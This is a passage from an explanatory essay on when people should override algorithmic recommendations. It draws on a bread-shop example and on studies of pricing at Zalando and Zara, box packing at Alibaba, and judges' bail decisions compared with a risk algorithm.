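| Hunch | 10 | 5 rolls | 25 rolls |
| All overrides | 20 | 27.5 rolls | 17.5 rolls |

A report that her overrides reduced the error by 10 rolls on average would encourage her to make more of both kinds. Separate figures show her that the first kind is worth keeping and the second is not. To produce them, the shop has to record the original proposal, her order, the actual demand and her reason, and record the reason before anyone knows the result.

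It also needs to examine the orders she did not change, or she won't learn which events she missed. These misses may not show up in sales records. If she accepts the suggested order of 200 rolls on the day of the fair and sells out by noon, the records show 200 ordered and 200 sold, which looks like a perfect forecast. The shop would have to note when the rolls ran out and estimate how many more it could have sold.

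Even with good records, a manager needs many overrides to learn whether they help. Suppose her overrides for specific events bring the order 5 rolls closer to demand on average, with a standard deviation of 20 rolls. After 16 overrides, the average benefit has a standard error of 5 rolls, so she can't distinguish it from luck. She needs 64 before the expected benefit is twice its standard error. A chain could reach that number sooner by pooling similar events across shops, but each manager would learn less about her own judgement.

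### Balancing the penalties

Feedback may not change behaviour if the manager pays a higher price for one kind of mistake. Let q be her probability that an override is right, F the penalty for a wrong override and C the penalty for wrongly accepting the software's proposal. As with the doctor's threshold for ordering a test, she minimises her expected penalty by overriding when

q > F ÷ (F + C)

If both mistakes are equally costly to the shop, she should override whenever q is above 50 percent, so F and C should be equal. In general, their ratio should match the ratio of the harms. Suppose she faces 100 doubtful orders, with q spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent:

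| Penalty for a wrong override | Penalty for a wrong acceptance | She overrides when q exceeds | Wrong overrides | Wrong acceptances | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 30 | 10 | 75% | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| 10 | 0 | Never | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A shop that reviews only overrides would consider the last policy a complete success. Setting equal penalties for wrong overrides and wrong acceptances is also not enough if one is easier to detect. If the shop notices every wrong override but only a third of wrong acceptances, it has to triple the penalty for the acceptances it catches. Paying for the accuracy of the final order avoids the need for separate penalties, but the shop can still miss an error when the product sells out.

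The bonuses in the third dots experiment show how to reward selective use. Participants earned two dollars only if they averaged at least 80 percent on easy displays, and someone who always followed the algorithm would probably miss that target. They earned another three dollars if they scored above 65 percent on hard displays in at least two of the six blocks, which was very difficult without the algorithm. Fifty of the 65 participants earned both bonuses. Because everyone was offered the same bonuses, the experiment can't show whether the scheme improved their choices. Incentives also can't give people skills they lack, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the radiologists in the X-ray experiment.

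### Advice that covers many steps

All of this is harder when the advice concerns a whole strategy, because people can accept it and still carry it out badly. Lee and Sinchaisri studied this in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, using a game from an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Players assign chopping, cooking and plating to virtual kitchen staff and try to complete four burgers in as few time steps as possible. After two rounds the chef leaves, and only the slower sous-chef and the server remain.

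An algorithm analysed earlier games and produced the tip that the server should cook twice. Past players most often recommended that the server cook once. The algorithm's tip looks wrong because the server needs 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef needs 8. Yet 19 percent of the players who received it found the best solution by the final round, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the others. Depending on the round, 24 to 48 percent of players followed the algorithm's tip, compared with 83 to 88 percent for the past players' tip.

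Lee and Sinchaisri analysed comments from the 247 people who had received the algorithm's tip. Many distrusted it because it seemed counterintuitive. Others tried it but could not fit it into their plan, or gave it up after a bad round. One player let the server cook twice and needed 41 steps, then went back to having the server cook once and took 38 steps in each remaining round. The best possible result was 34 steps. The player gave up the tip after one bad attempt, which is weak evidence about the tip itself.

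Paying for each round's result discourages such attempts. Trying the tip took this player about 3 more steps than the familiar method, while mastering it would have saved 4 steps in every later round. But the extra steps came first, and the saving was uncertain. Another participant complained of earning no bonus in the rounds spent trying the tip. An employer could offer practice rounds that don't affect pay, or show a complete schedule that uses the tip, though the study tested neither.

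In a follow-up study, three barriers were most closely related to whether people intended to use tips: distrust of a counterintuitive tip, bad results, and difficulty in carrying out the tip. People who said they liked structure and rules reported fewer barriers and complied more. These are correlations, so they don't show that removing a barrier would increase compliance.

Some players who rejected the tip tried it later, when their own plans stalled. One player ignored it for two rounds, taking 38 steps each time, then tried it and finished both remaining rounds in 34. Anyone reading a log of only the first two rounds would have concluded that this player overrides good advice.

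## What overrides do in working organisations

Suppose the bread manager raises an order from 200 rolls to 240, and customers buy 230. The shop can see that the software's order was 30 rolls too low and hers was 10 too high. Most decisions are harder to check. A judge who jails a defendant against an algorithm's advice never learns whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble, and a retailer that cuts a price doesn't see what it would have sold at the old one. To evaluate an override, researchers usually have to estimate what would have happened if the person had followed the advice.

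Comparing overridden recommendations with accepted ones doesn't solve this, because people tend to override recommendations in cases that look unusual. Suppose the manager's orders are off by 20 rolls on average when she changes the software's proposal and by 8 when she accepts it. Her changes could still have reduced the error if she made them on difficult days, when the proposals alone would have been off by 35 rolls.

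Some overrides would not show up in a log that compares only quantities. For example, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports a field experiment in which store managers put off orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing.

How to make a fair comparison depends on the decision. For forecasts, researchers can compare them with actual demand. For prices, a company can block overrides on randomly chosen products and compare those products with the rest. In many courts, chance largely determines which judge gets a case, so researchers can compare judges without worrying that some had more difficult defendants.

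### New products and old ones

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), by Kesavan and Kushwaha, describes a test at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average, according to the published version. The merchants did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing, but worse for mature and declining products.

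A likely reason is that a new product has a short sales record, which gives the tool little to learn from. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, supports this explanation. Managers there improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but made them worse when colleagues pressured them or they had the wrong incentives.

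The size of a change is a less reliable guide to whether it helps. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites research in which only large changes helped (Fildes and colleagues, 2009) and research in which only small ones did (Tan and Staats, 2016). Large changes should do better where people make them in response to a definite event and make small ones on a hunch, as in the bread example, but in other kinds of work a large change might just be a large mistake.

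### Blocking price changes at random

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) studied price overrides at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a weekly discount for each product, which can differ by country. Category managers, who specialise in one part of the range, can override it, and their overrides set about 7 percent of daily prices. They may notice a fashion trend before it shows up in the sales data. But they can only lower a price, and they set the same discount for every country.

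The researchers randomly chose products on which the managers' discounts would not take effect, without telling the managers. To limit the commercial risk, their first experiment used only the bottom half of overrides, ranked by how the predicted profit margin at the manager's price compared with the margin at the algorithm's price. It covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The next experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, and lasted 13 days.

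The table shows what blocking did to the products that managers had tried to discount:

| | Blocking only the least promising half | Blocking all overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237 percent gain is less dramatic than it sounds, because these products probably earned very little to begin with. When the researchers split the products by predicted margin, one of the two groups was losing money at the managers' prices.

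When the researchers blocked all overrides, the effects of good and bad ones roughly cancelled out. Blocking the half with the better predicted margins reduced profit. Blocking the other half seemed to raise it, though this could be due to chance. Zalando could therefore use predictions it already had to block the weaker overrides before they took effect.

Zalando limits how much the algorithm can change a price in one week and how large a discount it can set, but managers can exceed these limits. Huelden and colleagues believe this explains why some overrides were so profitable, since the company's own predictions also favoured them. The good overrides therefore did not necessarily draw on private information. If Huelden and colleagues are right, Zalando could get some of the same benefit by loosening the limits.

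Like selective automation, a filter based on the company's predictions can miss a fact that only a person knows. In the bread shop, it would stop the manager from adding extra rolls for the street fair.

The experiments also lasted only two weeks, so the effect on profit they measured may differ from the effect over a whole season. When Zalando blocked the managers' prices, it sold far fewer items and kept more stock, which it might later have had to sell at lower prices.

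### Managers who pursue an old goal

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied why managers override price recommendations. At Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, one manager per country decides each week how far to cut prices in clearance sales. In 2008, the company tested software that recommends the prices with the highest expected revenue, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8 percent in two countries. Zara then gradually introduced the software in the other countries. Managers earned more when revenue was higher, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations.

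In the winter sales of 2010, managers followed 61 percent of the price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46 percent where another firm ran them under a franchise. When managers departed from a recommendation, they usually set a lower price. The median recommendation was to leave a price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20 percent.

Before the software arrived, managers divided a product's remaining stock by its weekly sales to estimate when it would sell out, and cut the price if that was after the end of the sale period. This rule can reduce revenue. Suppose a store has 100 coats and would sell 80 at €50 or all 100 at €35. The higher price would bring in €4,000, which is €500 more than the lower one.

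Managers seem to have kept using the old rule. In Zara's own stores, each extra week that a product would take to sell out raised the chance of an override by 0.9 percentage points. Managers also used to merge price groups to reduce the number of decisions. Each additional price group made an override 2.6 percentage points more likely in Zara's own stores but 1.5 points less likely in franchises, perhaps because franchise managers used the software to save work.

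In 2011, Zara started showing managers the revenue they had earned as a share of what their initial stock would have brought in at full price. This made no clear difference. A year later, it added each manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year, which helped managers judge whether their current score was good. A manager with a score of 43, for example, could see that she had scored 39 the year before. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

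Zara made each change in all countries at once, so the evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment. The company's own stores serve as the comparison group, but their managers also saw the new figures and had helped to design the display. Among franchises, managers who had followed the fewest recommendations increased their compliance by 15 points, while those who had followed the most reduced it by 5. Some of that convergence would probably have happened anyway, because managers with unusually low or high compliance in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

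Revenue also improved as managers followed the software more. But the study doesn't separate overrides that lost money from those that reflected something the managers knew. The 2008 test is the better evidence that the software's prices were good on average.

### Changing the algorithm to suit the worker

People also override recommendations because they are hard to carry out. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), examines packing in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An algorithm prescribes which box workers should use and the order in which they should pack the items. It is designed to waste as little space as possible, but a person may need several attempts to achieve the tight fit it calculates.

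Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. According to Imdahl's slides summarising the research, about three quarters of the changes in box size were to a larger box, and packing then took about 50 percent longer. Sun and colleagues distinguish overrides made because the worker has more information and a better solution from those made because the worker can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly.

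The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and a new version of the algorithm changed its instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5 to 23.8 percent and cut average packing time by 4.5 percent.

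This is a practical example of planning advice around how likely people are to follow it. It suits the warehouse because workers there predictably have the same difficulty again and again. A lower override rate doesn't always mean that people have become more obedient, since here the recommendations changed.

Anticipating overrides can be a mistake when people override for bad reasons. Zara could have reduced overrides by recommending the large price cuts its managers preferred, but it would have lost the revenue the software was meant to produce.

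### Decisions about people

In hiring, bail and medicine, finding out whether an override was right takes much longer, and is often possible only for the people who were accepted or released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) summarises earlier findings. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who overrode recommendations often made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from medical guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were not justified by differences in how much patients stood to benefit.

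There are exceptions. In child-welfare screening, there is some evidence that caseworkers' overrides improved accuracy and reduced racial disparities. Medical guidelines are not algorithms, but they raise the same question of when an expert should depart from a rule that works well on average. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than others to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more.

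Angelova and colleagues' own study is the most detailed of these. It covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release, 54 percent of its recommendations to detain, and 18 percent of all its recommendations. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence, which makes their decisions easier to evaluate than most.

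### How the bail study compares judges with the algorithm

A judge may jail more people than the algorithm would just because the judge is more cautious, so Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or face a new arrest. Suppose also that if the algorithm had released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, 10 would have done the same. The judge's choices then led to two more cases of misconduct without releasing any more people.

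The judge jailed some of those 80, so nobody saw what they would have done if released. But other judges released nearly everyone with such low scores, and their defendants were comparable because judges on the same shift received cases more or less at random. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. For example, if misconduct is 11.5 percent when judges release 90 percent of the group and 12 percent when they release 95 percent, the line reaches 12.5 percent when they release everyone, which is 10 of the 80.

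### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

At the judges' existing release rates, their choices led to misconduct rates that were on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's choices would have. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. The second figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main result.

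Two findings suggest that experienced judges may have done worse than chance at choosing whom to release. First, judges who released more people did not see a higher rate of misconduct among them, as they should have if every judge had jailed the riskiest defendants first. Second, 15.9 percent of the defendants whom judges released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. That gap is only slightly larger than the standard error of the estimate, so it is weak evidence by itself. Even with the lower rate, releasing everyone would have led to more cases of misconduct, about 15 per 100 defendants instead of about 13, because judges released only 83 of every 100.

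The results were similar when the researchers allowed for other aims the judges might have had, by counting only violent offences or by weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. A more sophisticated algorithm beat about 95 percent of the judges.

Judges in this study had little chance to gather private information. They generally decided from a written report before speaking to anyone, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. The report did contain facts that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness and signs of mental illness. Judges who question defendants at length may have more to add, but this study can't show how much.

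### What the better judges did differently

About 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, and luck doesn't seem to explain it. If a judge's estimated misconduct rate was one percentage point above the algorithm's in the first half of the period, it was still 0.69 points above, on average, in the second half.

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to find out what set the better ones apart. The "high-skill" group is loosely defined, since it includes every judge with more than a 10 percent chance of beating the algorithm. As a group, these judges reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the others raised it by 3.5 points.

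The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Unlike in the hiring study, a judge's skill could not be predicted from the number of overrides. Nor could it be predicted from experience, gender, political affiliation or a law degree. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only clear link among several the researchers tested, so it could be a coincidence.

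The difference seems to lie in how judges used facts that the algorithm lacked. The researchers used the facts available to the algorithm to model how each group of judges usually treated a defendant with a given record. The better judges achieved lower misconduct rates than the model of their own habits, so their departures from habit probably reflected useful information. The other judges did worse than their model. Because the researchers sorted the judges by their results, luck may exaggerate this contrast.

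Research on pricing shows a similar pattern. Huelden and colleagues describe an experiment by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), who built a model of salespeople's past pricing and found that its recommendations raised profits. Such a model applies a person's usual rules consistently.

Angelova and colleagues found several possible sources of inconsistency among the weaker judges:

- They were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact said much about risk.
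- They were more likely than the better judges to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, although these did predict misconduct.
- They set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often. The judge then has to guess what a defendant can afford, and a wrong guess can free a risky defendant or jail a safe one.
- They responded to news about other people. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no such change, though the difference between the groups is only borderline significant.

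The better judges more often required treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or supervision before trial. In a survey, they said they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts matter, but did not test such training.

### When judges respond to the recommendation itself

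Recommendations can influence even judges who often override them. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding bail recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. A plausible reason is that judges attract less blame for a release that turns out badly if they followed a recommendation.

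Fear of blame can also make judges stricter. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined judges facing competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny reduced overrides without making decisions noticeably more accurate.

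Risk tools seem to have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reach this conclusion in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on bail, sentencing and parole, mostly from the United States. They point to frequent overrides and to how little is known about when those overrides help. Their review was not systematic, so it may have missed relevant studies.

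Pretrial tools also leave room for improvement. According to a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six of them had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, well below the X-ray algorithm's 0.85. The bail study shows that most judges could not improve on the tool's predictions, although a few could.

### Discretion by person, by case or both

An organisation that wants to keep the good overrides could restrict who makes them or when people can make them. The spare-parts and Zalando experiments support restrictions by case, and the bail study suggests that the person matters too. Suppose two managers each make ten overrides for new products and ten for established ones. The table shows how many rolls closer to demand each override brings the order on average:

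| | New products | Established products |
|---|---|---|
| Manager A | +10 | +2 |
| Manager B | +4 | −8 |

If the shop allows every override, it gains 80 rolls in total. If it allows only Manager A's overrides, it gains 120, and if it allows overrides only for new products, it gains 140. The shop gains the most, 160 rolls, if it blocks only Manager B's overrides for established products.

The best rule also needs the most data, because the shop has to estimate four averages from ten overrides each instead of two from twenty each. Restrictions by case are usually easier to justify because a company can combine records from all its managers. These restrictions also treat all managers alike and still apply when a new one takes over.

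Assessing one person's overrides takes a surprising amount of evidence. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, including roughly 110 overrides, but most of its estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show how well they did. Bread orders are easier to score, but a good record can still be due to luck.

An organisation can allow for luck by moving each person's result toward the average for everyone. Suppose overrides across a chain of shops move orders 2 rolls further from demand on average, and managers' true averages vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 4 rolls. The benefit of any single override varies with a standard deviation of 20. One manager's last 16 overrides brought her orders 6 rolls closer on average. This result has a standard error of 5 rolls, so the best estimate of her true average moves only part of the way from −2 to +6:

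share of the way = 4² ÷ (4² + 5²) = 39 percent

That puts her true average at about +1, barely enough to justify letting her continue. If she had achieved the same result over 100 overrides, the standard error would be 2 rolls, the share would be 80 percent and the estimate would be +4.4.

A company should also avoid blocking all overrides of one kind, because it would then not find out when managers get better at them or when the algorithm gets worse. It could let a small random share of the overrides it would otherwise block take effect, and block a small random share of those it normally allows. Some of these decisions will cost money, so this approach suits bread orders and discounts better than bail.
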